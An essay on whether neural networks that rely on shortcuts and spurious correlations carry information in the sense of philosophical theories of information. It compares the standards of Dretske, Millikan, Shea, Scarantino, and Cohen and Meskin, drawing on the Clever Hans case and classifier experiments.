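# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations as a test of lawful information in trained networks

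## Lawful information, trained networks and shortcuts

Informational semantics is a family of philosophical theories that explain what a state is about by the information it carries. On such a theory, a state inside a brain or a machine is about cows because it depends in some regular way on the presence of cows. A coincidental match is not enough, because the state must be one that would have been different if there had been no cow. Shortcut learning is a common fault of trained neural networks, the programs behind most image and speech recognition. A network with this fault gets its answers right by responding to something that accompanies its target, such as the grass around a cow, and makes mistakes when one appears without the other. As long as the two appear together, some state of the network correlates with cows on nearly every test. Whether that state carries information about cows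 is a philosophical question, but the answer affects how we should expect the network to respond to a cow on a beach.

### Clever Hans

Much the same question arose in Berlin in 1904 about a horse named Hans. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, showed him every day in a courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He could apparently also tell the time, spell words using a numbered table of letters, and give the day of the week for a date. Several naturalists and horsemen said they were convinced.

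The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse by asking questions to which nobody present knew the answer. His book *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911) reports a series in which Hans had to tap the number on a card that only he could see. He was right in 8% of 49 such tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. In one run, von Osten asked the questions and the two kinds of test alternated. Hans tapped 14 for a card with an 8, then tapped 8 once von Osten knew the number. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total. In a spelling test, Pfungst made sure that he knew the places of only two letters in the table, *a* and *s*. Hans tapped those two correctly and missed all the rest.

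Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders, 15 centimetres square. Hans strained so hard to see round them that Pfungst had to count some trials as undecided. Hans answered correctly in only two of the 35 tests (6%) in which he certainly could not see the questioner, compared with 89% of the 56 in which he could.

At the exhibitions, Hans could nearly always see a questioner who knew the right number, so nobody could tell whether he needed the number itself, the questioner's knowledge of it, or a clear view of the questioner. Tests with questioners who didn't know the number separated it from anyone's knowledge of it. Tests with the blinders kept the questioner's knowledge in place but blocked Hans's view. Hans had failed with ignorant questioners before, but his admirers said that the sensitive animal noticed their ignorance and lost respect for them.

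Tests that only partly removed a correlation also misled people. Von Osten's own blinders were smaller, and in 39 of 108 trials with them it was unclear whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those trials correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which meant that Hans was right a little over half the time without seeing the questioner, so vision seemed unnecessary. In the calendar test Hans named 4 of 14 weekdays correctly, and his keeper, who was standing by, turned out to have known those four.

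The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. People bent forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. He asked for three plus four but held still until 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave the same result. They were interventions in the strict sense, because Pfungst changed one factor and kept the others fixed. They showed him what the tapping depended on, while the failures alone had shown only what it did not depend on.

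Machine learning researchers have named an effect after the horse. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) defines the Clever Hans effect as strong performance that a model achieves through unintended features of its data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses Pfungst's test alongside an image classifier that recognised horses largely by a copyright tag.

### Dretske's definition

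What exactly did Hans's tapping lack? The American philosopher Fred Dretske supplied a way of putting it in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restated the central definition. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *s* is a thing at the source of the signal, *F* is a condition it may be in, and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1. The second half of the formula excludes cases in which *k* alone makes it certain that *s* is *F*. Background knowledge can also increase the information someone gets from a signal. A chess player who hears that a knight is not on one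 square learns that it is on another, if the player knows that other pieces occupy the remaining squares it could have moved to. For a thermometer or a network, *k* can be empty, since Dretske held that information flows between instruments that have no knowledge.

Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal might make it 0.91 probable that *s* is *F* and 0.91 probable that *s* is *G*, and so carry both pieces of information, yet not carry the information that *s* is both, because the joint probability could fall below the threshold (to about 0.83, if the two are independent). Second, if C carries the information that B, and B the information that A, then C ought to carry the information that A, as a photocopy of a photocopy still shows the original text. With a threshold below 1, small losses at each link can add up until the last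 signal no longer carries the information that A. Third, somebody who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that this person has the information either. Other philosophers have accepted weaker standards, but his is the natural starting point because it is the clearest about coincidence.

The probability of 1 in the definition has to rest on a lawful, or *nomic*, dependence, meaning a connection that holds because of a law or a stable regularity. A perfect match in a record of events is not enough, because it can be a coincidence. Dretske imagines that, by pure chance, A dials B's number whenever C dials D's. D's telephone then rings every time A is dialling B, and a log of the calls would show a perfect match. Yet the ringing of D's telephone carries no information about what A is doing, because the two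 events are independent and the match does not change the probability of either.

Dretske's test for such a connection is whether it supports counterfactuals, that is, whether it would still have held in relevant cases that did not occur. Suppose a thermometer on the wall of one room reads 72°F, and a room in another house also happens to be at 72°F. The reading matches both rooms but carries information only about the first, because the thermometer would not have read 72 if the first room had been at a different temperature, whereas the other room's temperature makes no difference to the reading. Similarly, suppose all the spheres a person ever meets happen to be plastic. A state of that person's brain can depend on a thing's being spherical without depending on its being plastic, in which case it carries the information that the thing is a sphere but not that it is plastic. Counting the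 spheres the person has met would not reveal this difference, because all of them were plastic.

In *Laws of Nature*, Dretske (1977) imagines that every dog ever born at sea has been, and will be, a cocker spaniel. It does not follow that dachshunds bred on a ship would have spaniel puppies. The generalisation is true without exception, but we cannot infer from it what would happen in a case that never occurs. Extending it to more actual cases would not help. This is a problem for anyone working with trained networks, because a data set, however large, contains only cases that did happen.

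### How a classifier learns, and what a test of it shows

An image classifier is in effect a long formula that turns the pixel values of a picture into a score for each possible label. It is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The value that a unit, or a group of units, takes for a given picture is its *activation*. The weights start out more or less random, so the scores are useless at first. Training feeds in labelled pictures, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times over.

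This procedure uses only pixels, labels and an error to reduce, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the error, whether or not that pattern is part of a cow. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. One of those functions might respond to the shape of the animal and another to green at the bottom of the picture.

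An activation is the obvious candidate for Dretske's *r*. Some group of units takes high values when the network labels a picture "cow", and one can ask whether those values guarantee that the picture contains a cow, and whether any lawful connection makes this so.

Developers usually check a network by splitting their examples at random, training on one portion (the training set) and measuring accuracy on the other (the test set). This guards against a network that has merely memorised its examples. If the test set is large, it also guards against a pattern that appeared in the training pictures by chance, since such a pattern should be absent from a fresh sample. Good test results therefore show that a correlation is a feature of the source of the examples, but they do not show why the source has that feature.

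In another of Dretske's examples from 1977, someone draws two dozen marbles at random from an urn, finds them all red, and so has good reason to expect that most of the others are red. If someone had deliberately picked out two dozen red marbles, the sample would look the same but would give no such reason, because the conclusion depends on how the sample was chosen. A random split of a data set is like a fair draw from one urn. It supports conclusions about that data set, but a deployed network will sooner or later encounter data from elsewhere.

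In a toy experiment described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their form. At least three rules would have worked on the first test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the right answers when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so a score on such a test can't show which rule the network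 learned.

In the original pictures, the network's "star" activation matched the presence of a star almost perfectly. But the activation would have been much the same if a moon had been at the top right, so by Dretske's conditions it carried information about position.

A cue of this kind can even make a network look better than one trained without it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately added the sound of a cough to every recording labelled "happy" in a collection of emotional speech. They trained on four recording sessions and tested on a fifth. The network's score for "happy", on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.761 with the original recordings to 0.943 with the coughs.

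### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. Many possible rules do badly even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on held-out examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both the training data and the held-out examples, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the rule the developers intended would still succeed. The definition therefore depends on what the developers intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

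A spurious correlation is a property of the data, whether or not a network uses it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) divides input features into those that are relevant to solving a task as intended and those that are not. Any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the target is spurious, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts with a more statistical definition, in which the relationship between two variables is "coincidental or confounded by an external variable". Its formal version adds that the irrelevant attribute does not predict the label and occurs with more than one label in the training data, as when sand appears in images of a few cows as well as other animals.

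Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, and the stars and moons example supports them. Position always predicted shape in the training pictures, so the network could not use the data to distinguish the two rules. A definition that requires exceptions would miss this case.

Researchers use "spurious" more loosely than either definition allows. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that explained spuriousness in causal terms. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a spurious correlation fails to generalise to new data. In another 104, the complaint was that the feature was irrelevant to the task. So an engineer who calls a correlation spurious mostly means that the developers did not want the model to use it.

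A spurious correlation need not be accidental. An accidental correlation, in the sense that matters for Dretske, is one that nothing sustains, so there is no reason to expect it in the next case. (Steinmann and colleagues use "accidental" differently, for correlations that nobody put into the data on purpose.) Bell and Wang give two examples. In a small sample, the phase of the moon may appear to correlate with air pollution, but this accidental correlation vanishes in a new sample. The height of the tides also correlates with the brightness of the night. A statistician will call this spurious too, because neither causes the other and the moon influences both. But the correlation is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well.

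Dretske would have accepted the moonlight example, since a common cause can be lawful enough to carry information. He contrasts tea leaves with a barometer. Tea leaves carry no information about anyone's future, even when a reading happens to come true, because their arrangement does not depend on what anyone is going to do. A barometer does not cause tomorrow's rain, but its reading depends on atmospheric conditions and so, indirectly, on the weather to come.

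Many of the correlations behind shortcuts at least partly resemble the barometer. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, and grazing cows are usually on grass. Even a correlation that data collection creates may have a cause, such as one photographer's habit of signing pictures, but that habit is not a law of nature and may not hold outside the data set.

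Hans is another example. When the questioner knew the sum and stood in view, the questioner's expectation of the answer influenced their head movements, which in turn guided Hans's hoof taps. This connection between the sum and the taps was reliable enough to convince a zoo director, but it didn't show that Hans could add, and it broke when the questioner didn't know the sum or was out of sight.

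So finding that a network uses a spurious correlation does not establish what its activations carry information about. The cue and target may be correlated purely by chance, as with the two telephones. Their connection may be as firm as the one between moonlight and tides, or it may hold only while certain circumstances last, as in the courtyard in Berlin. For a given network, researchers have to find out whether the activation depends on the target through a connection that would have held in cases the data do not contain, and what evidence would show this.

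## Choosing how lawful a correlation has to be

Suppose that a network's "cow" activation responds only to the shape of the animal, and that 99 of every 100 pictures that produce a high value contain a cow. The hundredth contains a life-size plastic cow. Under Dretske's 1981 definition, none of these activations carries the information that there is a cow in the picture, because the probability of a cow is 0.99 and the definition requires 1. Most people would judge this detector more favorably, and philosophers have since proposed several weaker standards, the weakest of which accepts outright coincidences. Whether a shortcut carries information depends a good deal on the standard one adopts, and each weaker standard gives up something that Dretske had a reason to want.

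### Certainty backed by a law

Scarantino points out in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015) that Dretske's 1981 book contains two definitions of information. One is the formula that requires a probability of 1, relative to what the receiver already knows. Under the other, which leaves out the receiver, a signal carries the information that *s* is *F* when a law of nature or logic guarantees that *s* is *F*, given the signal. Dretske offered the second definition to explain what he meant by a probability of 1, but it is stricter, because a correlation can be perfect without a law that guarantees it.

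Of his three reasons for setting such a high standard, the most relevant to networks is the concern that information can be lost along a chain of signals. In a network, signals pass from the scene to the pixels and then through each layer to the label. If a chain has twenty links, each 99% reliable, and errors are independent and never cancel out, the last signal is right only about 82% of the time.

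Patrick Suppes and Ruth Millikan both made the common complaint that almost no real signal qualifies. Scarantino gives three examples from the sciences of mind: a vervet monkey's alarm call is a sign of an eagle, a frown is a sign of anger, and the shape of a track in the snow is a sign of a deer. None of these signs makes its object certain. The demand for laws makes it even harder for a signal to qualify. Philosophers usually take a law to hold at all times and places and to mention no particular individuals, and no law of that kind connects frowns with anger, or grass with cows.

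Dretske answered that we can treat some circumstances, which he called channel conditions, as fixed. When a doorbell rings, we do not have to consider whether the wires have crossed or a demon is pressing the button. Scarantino accepts this for the sake of argument but offers a case that is harder to set aside. Children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, so the probability that a visitor is at the door stays below 1.

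Dretske had left some room for imperfect signals, however. In the 1983 summary of his book, he writes that one event can carry information *about* another when a lawful regularity connects them, and that the regularity may be statistical. Only the information *that* something is so requires a probability of 1. By this distinction, the activation in the plastic-cow example carries information about cows, but never the information that a cow is there.

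Dretske's definition also makes information *factive*, meaning that a signal can carry the information that *s* is *F* only if *s* is *F*. He compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Many who adopted weaker, probabilistic standards dropped this requirement along with the demand for laws, but the two are separate. The complaint that too few signals qualify is about how strong the connection between signal and fact must be, so it gives no reason to say that an activation caused by a plastic cow carries the information that a real cow is present.

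A philosopher can therefore keep both requirements and add that information alone does not determine what an activation represents, so some further fact must, such as what the activation is for. This position is consistent, but it makes information rare and leaves the further fact to provide most of the explanation of what animals and networks respond to.

### A reason why the correlation lasts

Dretske himself relaxed the lawfulness requirement in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). *Building Belief* (Stich 1990) summarises the new account, which is based on indication. One condition indicates another if it occurs only when the other does and would not have occurred without the other. Some condition must also explain why the correlation persists, but Dretske now allowed that condition to be "lawful or otherwise".

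Dretske again used the example of a doorbell. In his neighbourhood, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door, because nothing else there presses doorbells. It would not indicate this in a neighbourhood where animals regularly pressed them. The difference is due to local circumstances, not to a law of nature about bells. Dretske thought that many of the internal signs animals use to find food are likewise reliable only in the animal's natural habitat or somewhere like it.

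This suits the correlations behind many shortcuts. If one photographer adds a tag to every picture of a horse and no other picture in the collection has that tag, the tag indicates a horse as long as the habit lasts. Dretske's two telephones still don't qualify, because nothing explains why A and C would keep dialling at the same moments.

Scarantino welcomes the removal of laws but objects that it deals with only half of the complaint. The correlation still has to be perfect, even if only locally, and most of the correlations that animals rely on are imperfect.

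Stich raises a different problem, about where a locality ends. Monarch butterflies taste foul to birds, and viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but lack the poison. Where there are only monarchs, the brain state that makes a bird avoid the butterflies indicates monarchs, but where both species are common, it indicates only that the butterfly is one or the other. In a region with both species at one end, only monarchs at the other, and ever fewer viceroys in between, Stich sees no principled point at which the state begins to indicate monarchs alone. So when a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, we can't say whether it has mistaken the butterfly for a monarch or correctly recognised a monarch-or-viceroy. The same doubt arises over the plastic cow, which the network may have mistaken for a cow or correctly recognised as a cow-shaped thing.

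A defender can accept borderline cases, like those of "tall" and "bald". At any point in Stich's region, one can still count how often the bird's state accompanies a monarch. But this answer makes indication a matter of degree, and the 1988 account did not treat it that way.

### A true counterfactual

In Dretske's 1988 account, the signal must not have occurred if its object had been absent, and something must explain why this is so. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed in 2006 to keep the counterfactual and, as Scarantino describes their theory, to drop the requirement that a law underwrite it. In their version, *x*'s being *F* carries the information that *y* is *G* when this conditional is true:

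If *y* were not *G*, *x* would not have been *F*.

The conditional must also be non-vacuous, meaning that its "if" clause must be possible. Logicians usually count a conditional with an impossible "if" clause as automatically true. Without this requirement, every activation in every network would carry the information that 7 is prime, since it is impossible for 7 not to be prime.

Part of the motive for using only counterfactuals was a problem about probability that Barry Loewer had raised in 1983. Dretske's formula needs the probability of a condition at the source, given the signal, and it is hard to say what sort of probability this is. If it is a frequency in the record of actual events, an exceptionless coincidence has a probability of 1, and the log of telephone calls counts as carrying information. If it is a propensity, meaning the tendency of an arrangement to produce an outcome,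 it runs from source to signal, and the formula needs the reverse. A cow in front of a camera may tend to produce a certain picture, but the picture has no tendency to have had a cow in front of the camera. If it is a degree of belief, information depends on believers, whereas Dretske hoped to explain belief in terms of information. A purely counterfactual theory does not have to choose among these interpretations.

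The counterfactual condition is also less strict. Suppose an activation that responds to a cow's shape is high for a particular photograph of a cow in a field. If the cow had been absent, the photograph would most likely have shown an empty field, and the activation would have been low. The activation therefore carries the information that there is a cow, even though plastic cows exist elsewhere and would also have made it high.

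Scarantino and Hilmi Demir both published criticisms in 2008, and Cohen and Meskin replied to them. One difficulty is that any theory of this kind can deny that there is information in cases where somebody plainly learns something. Suppose a peanut is under one of four shells, and a player has already found the first two empty. When the player finds the third empty too, they learn that the peanut is under the fourth. But if the peanut had not been under the fourth shell, it might have been under the first or second, and the third would still have been empty. The natural answer is that the player's knowledge rests on all three findings together, because the first three shells would not all have been empty if the peanut had not been under the fourth.

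Counterfactuals also often have no clear truth value until one says what stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on pictures of stars and moons, and a star at the top right produced a high "star" activation. It is unclear whether the activation would have been low if the object had not been a star. If the researchers had kept to their rule for placing objects, a moon would have been in one of the other two corners, and the activation would have been low. If a moon had taken the star's place, the activation would have stayed high. A defender of the theory can insist that information depends on which counterfactual is true, not on which one people have in mind. That keeps the theory objective, but anyone testing a network still has to decide whether to hold the position or the rule fixed.

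Conjunctions also cause trouble for counterfactual tests. On the usual account, we evaluate a counterfactual by considering the possibility that departs least from what actually happened. Suppose a classifier responds only to a tag on pictures of horses, and the photographer could easily have forgotten the tag but would hardly have photographed anything other than a horse. The smallest change that removes the combination of horse and tag is a picture of the same horse without the tag. The classifier's activation would then have been low, so it carries the information that there is a horse and a tag. But if there had been a tag and no horse, the activation would have been high, so it need not carry the information that there is a horse. It is peculiar for a state to carry a conjunction without carrying one of its parts, and under Dretske's definition it is impossible, because if a conjunction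 has a probability of 1, so does each of its parts. The practical remedy is to test the counterfactual separately for each part and ignore a success with the pair.

### A changed probability, for a single reason

The other way to relax Dretske's definition is to keep the probabilities and let them fall below 1. In *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, Stegmann separates two things that people call correlation: how often B accompanies A, and whether A raises the probability of B. If B occurs in 20% of cases with A and never without it, A raises the probability of B from 0 to 0.2. If B also occurs in 20% of cases without A, then A makes no difference to the probability of B, although B accompanies A just as often. Similarly, if 70% of pictures contain cows, a network that labels pictures "cow" at random will be right 70% of the time it uses that label, but the label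 will carry no information about any of the pictures.

Millikan's 2000 account of this weaker kind of information requires a correlation between sign and signified, and a reason "grounded in natural necessity" why it extends from one time or place to another. The reason need not be that one causes the other. Some marine bacteria in the northern hemisphere find water that is poor in oxygen by following the earth's magnetic field downwards. The field does not remove the oxygen, but both facts are stable. Stegmann notes that Millikan did not say which of the two kinds of correlation she meant. Nicholas Shea, in 2007, chose the raising of probability. In his version, *R* carries correlational information that condition *C* obtains if, for a common natural reason within some region of space and time,

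chance(*C* | *R* occurs) > chance(*C* | *R* does not occur).

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, refined this into what he calls exploitable correlational information. Take two things, *a* and *b*. The fact that *a* is in state *F* carries such information about whether *b* is in state *G* if, throughout some region for each of them,

P(*Gb* | *Fa*) > P(*Gb*),

and one and the same ("univocal") reason accounts for this everywhere in those regions. A signal that lowers the probability, again for one reason, counts as well. The direction must also be constant. If green at the bottom of a picture made cows more likely in some parts of a region and less likely in others, with no way of telling which, it would be of no use in that region as a whole.

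Shea explains the need for a single reason with an imaginary shade of green, green-123. On meat, it is a sign of a bacterium that makes people ill. Someone who has been ill after eating green-123 meat concludes that anything of that colour is poisonous, and so avoids certain vegetables too. The person happens to be right about the vegetables, because green-123 in leaves is a sign of a toxin that deters animals from eating the plant.

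Suppose that 10% of all meat is poisonous but 80% of green-123 meat is, and that 5% of leaves are poisonous but 60% of green-123 leaves are. The colour raises the probability of poison in both regions. The reason is always the bacterium in meat and always the plants' defences in leaves, so each region meets the definition on its own. The two regions combined don't meet it, because no single reason covers all the cases, even though the colour still raises the probability of poison in every part. The person learned from meat, and the bacterium gives them no grounds for an expectation about leaves.

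A network trained on photographs of meat could be lucky in the same way. If it then scored well on photographs of leaves, its developers would still have no grounds for trusting it with mushrooms, even though success on data from a new source usually passes for good evidence of a general rule. To find out whether this success was luck, they would have to know why the colour goes with poison in each place, which they could not learn from another test score.

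A single reason can also apply far beyond the cases someone has met. A person who has counted the rings of a few trees may conclude that a tree has one ring for each year of its age. If they later find a tree with forty-two rings, a number they have never seen before, they will still judge its age correctly, because the same process produced these rings. Developers hope for this kind of success when they test a network on unfamiliar inputs, and on Shea's account the cause of the correlation distinguishes it from luck with the leaves.

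In a 2004 book, Millikan held that for a sign to carry information, the correlation must be strong enough to have influenced the sign's use, through natural selection or learning. Stegmann objects that this makes information depend on the history of its users, rather than being there for an animal to find. Shea's definition sets no minimum strength. Even a very weak sign of a predator may be worth acting on, because ignoring it can be fatal. Millikan's condition is easy to meet for a trained network, since if training has led the network to use a cue, the correlation has already influenced that use.

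Millikan later rejected the whole approach, mainly because it relies on regions. Any object belongs to countless regions, some of them absurdly shaped, and the probabilities differ between them. She concluded that Shea's 2007 definition did not pick out anything definite. Shea later answered that no single region needs to be privileged, because the relevant region is the one in which the organism operates. The problem then becomes how to choose the circumstances, and for a network, the people who deploy it make that choice.

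The definition also doesn't specify how to count reasons. Cows stand on grass in both Wisconsin and Switzerland because they eat it, which looks like one reason, but we could also cite the separate decisions of many farmers. It seems sensible to count reasons as the same when a change that removed the correlation in one place would also remove it in the other. By that test, grazing is one reason, while the bacterium and the plant toxin are two, because curing all the meat would not affect the leaves.

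### Coincidences that carry information

Even this is too demanding for Scarantino. In his theory, a signal *r* carries information about *s*'s being *F*, relative to background data *d*, whenever

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *d*) ≠ P(*s* is *F* | *d*).

On Scarantino's account, a signal carries information about a state if it raises or lowers the state's probability, even if there is no reason for the correlation. The background data are a set of propositions, whether or not anyone knows them. Scarantino measures the change by the base-2 logarithm of the state's probability given the signal divided by its probability without the signal. If a source has four equally likely states and a signal raises the probability of one from 0.25 to 0.8, the signal supports that state by log₂(0.8/0.25), or about 1.7 bits. A full description of the signal's information includes both the change and the final probability.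 If 80% of the pictures contained cows anyway, a reading of 0.8 for "cow" would carry no information, because the probability would not have changed.

Scarantino uses an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show that a coincidence can carry information. All the coins in Goodman's pocket happen to be silver. If you know this and then hear that a certain coin is in the pocket, you learn that the coin is silver. Scarantino grants that the correlation does not support counterfactuals, because a copper coin would not have turned to silver if someone had put it in the pocket. He also grants that we cannot project it into the future, because the next coin to go in may be copper. We cannot rely on such correlations to persist, but he thinks this bears on when information is transmitted *reliably*. He argues that Millikan and Shea confused that question with the question of what information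 is.

Dretske considered almost the same case and came to the opposite conclusion. He conceded that someone who knew of the coincidence between the two telephones could predict one call from the other, but he held that the calls would still be statistically independent. He added that he could not see how anyone could know that the coincidence would persist. He and Scarantino disagree about what the probabilities are. Dretske takes them to be features of the world that a coincidence does not change. Scarantino takes them to measure how strongly a body of evidence, which can include a list of coincidences, supports a conclusion.

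The example works on Scarantino's reading, but mostly because of the background data. "All the coins in the pocket are silver" already covers every coin the signal could be about. A network has no equivalent when it is given a picture from a new source. Its weights reflect regularities in the training pictures, and it is uncertain whether those regularities hold for the new picture.

Critics have also objected to dropping the requirement of truth. On Scarantino's theory, an alarm call can carry information about eagles when no eagle is present, whereas Millikan requires that the thing signified actually occur. Scarantino replies that even a false alarm can give the monkeys true information, namely that an eagle is more likely than it was. He also imagines a patient with a 10% chance each of dengue, measles and flu, whose fever changes these to 0.01%, 99% and 10.01%. If a sign requires only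 a non-accidental pattern and the truth of what it signifies, then fever is a sign of dengue in any patient who has dengue, although it makes dengue a thousand times less likely. This is a good argument against Millikan's combination of requirements, but not against Dretske's theory, on which such a fever could never carry the information that the patient has dengue.

An ordinary die shows that Dretske's worries about chains and conjunctions were well founded. A roll of 1 makes it more likely (in fact certain) that the roll was 3 or lower, and a roll of 3 or lower is more likely to be a 2 or 3. But a roll of 1 rules out 2 and 3, so information in the weak sense does not always pass along a chain. It may not combine either. Learning that the roll was 1 or 3 makes "1 or 2" more likely and "2 or 3" more likely, but they can both be true only if the roll was 2, which is ruled out.

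An activation can correlate with grass, and grass with cows, without the activation correlating with cows. This matters for shortcuts because people often infer the third correlation from the first two. If the activation responds mainly to the grass on golf courses, a cow may be less likely when it is active. Anyone who adopts a probabilistic standard therefore has to measure the correlation between the activation and cows directly.

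A high probability can also depend heavily on circumstances. Stegmann imagines a forest in which footprints of a certain shape raise the probability of quails by 94%. If the forest also had a large population of pheasants with indistinguishable feet, the increase would be only 54%. Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini had earlier described information in terms of reliable correlations, which hold across a range of future and counterfactual circumstances. Stegmann points out that this is an extra condition their formula did not contain. In machine learning, a test score on held-out data measures a correlation's strength only under the conditions the data came from.

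Scarantino (2015) deliberately leaves the condition out of the definition, but he allows that it may be needed to explain how information gives rise to representation, since only reliably transmitted information is likely to do so. What an activation is about is a question about representation, so even Scarantino, whose standard is the most permissive, expects that coincidences will probably not be enough to answer it.

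### The standards applied to a network that responds to grass

Suppose a network's "cow" activation responds to grass, and cows in its pictures usually stand on grass because they graze. By Dretske's 1981 definition, the activation does not carry the information that there is a cow, because some fields have no cows. It fails his 1988 version for the same reason, unless the pictures come from a collection in which grass never appears without a cow and something explains why. It also fails the counterfactual standard wherever the most likely alternative to a cow in a field is the same field without the cow. By Millikan's and Shea's definitions, the activation does carry correlational information about cows, because grass makes a cow more likely within the places where cows graze, and does so for one reason. It also carries this information on Scarantino's theory, and would even if cows and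 grass had come together by chance.

So a shortcut can meet a respectable standard of non-accidental information. But Shea does not think that a state represents everything it correlates with. For him, the correlation that matters is the one that explains, without help from any other, how a system came to perform its task successfully. A frog's eye has cells that respond to little black things, but this helps explain how frogs came to catch flies only if we add that little black things tend to be nutritious insects. The cells' correlation with nutritious insects needs no such addition, so Shea chooses that one. If training plays the part that evolution plays for the frog, the same reasoning suggests that the grass activation represents cows badly rather than grass well. Dretske's definitions suggest that it represents grass, because the activation depends on grass whether or not there is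 a cow.

The choice of standard therefore depends on what one needs to know about the network. For a fixed set of pictures, Scarantino's measure is enough, and a coincidental correlation serves as well as a lawful one. To learn why the network labelled one particular picture as it did, one should examine the counterfactual and state what stays fixed. Most people who evaluate a network want to know whether it will keep working on new pictures, and Millikan and Shea's standard is the most useful for them. It tolerates errors, which every network makes, and requires them to find the reason for a correlation and ask whether that reason still holds where they plan to use the network.

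| Standard | Probability 1? | A law? | A true counterfactual? | A reason for persistence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of the law | Yes, the law itself |
| Dretske, 1988 | Yes, in local conditions | No | Yes | Yes, "lawful or otherwise" |
| Cohen and Meskin, 2006 | No | No | Yes, and not vacuously | No |
| Millikan, 2000, and Shea, 2007 and 2018 | No; for Shea, a changed probability within a region | No exceptionless law, but a basis in nature | No | Yes; for Shea, a single one throughout the region |
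| Scarantino, 2015 | No; any change relative to background data | No | No | No |

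## Finding the link that may be accidental and breaking it

We have to find where a correlation lies before we can ask why it lasts. A cow in a field affects a network only through a photograph, and the network responds to some property of that photograph, called the cue. The match between cows and a "cow" activation therefore depends on two links, one from the target (the cow) to the cue and one from the cue to the activation.

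### Why any accident lies between the target and the cue

After training, a network's weights are fixed, so the same pixels always produce the same activation. Some systems add random numbers on purpose, but the weights still fix the probability of each result. We can also edit a photo, for example by turning a green field yellow, and see what the activation would have been. The link from cue to activation therefore supports counterfactuals, whatever the cue is. If an activation matches cows only by accident, the accidental link must be the one between cows and the cue.

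This is true only if we name the cue correctly. "Grass" is a human label for some pattern in the pixels. A unit that responds to a fine, bright-green texture will also respond to artificial turf, and may not respond to a dry meadow. In that case the cue is the texture, and the correlation between that texture and real grass could also be accidental.

Chance also affects which cue a network learns. From a different random start, the same pictures might have produced a network that responds to the sky. But the trained network relies on its cue just as firmly as if chance had played no part.

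Under Dretske's *xerox principle*, information passes along a chain, as from a text to a photocopy of a photocopy, if every link carries it. The principle does not cover broken links, but a related result in information theory does. If the cue is the only route from the animal to the activation, the activation cannot carry more information about the animal than the cue does. For example, a network that relies only on grass to detect cows can get no more information about cows than the grass carries, however well it detects grass.

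### Two units, one for the ground and one for the animal

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 pictures of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 pictures of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. Unit A in a network fires (takes a high value) whenever the ground is grass. Unit B responds to the animal's outline and fires for 90% of cows and 10% of camels on either ground.

Claude Shannon's *mutual information* measures how much each unit reveals about the animal. As Scarantino explains, it is an average of the logarithms that measure how far a single signal changes the probability of a single state:

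I(animal; unit) = Σ p(animal, unit) × log₂ [ p(animal | unit) / p(animal) ]

The sum covers the four combinations of cow or camel with firing or silent. Without a signal, each animal has a probability of 0.5, so a perfect detector would carry 1 bit. In 95% of the pictures, unit A raises the probability of the animal that is there to 0.95, a gain of log₂ 1.9, or 0.926 bits. In the other 5% it lowers that probability to 0.05, a loss of 3.322 bits. The average is 0.95 × 0.926 − 0.05 × 3.322, or about 0.71 bits. The same sum for unit B is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, or about 0.53 bits.

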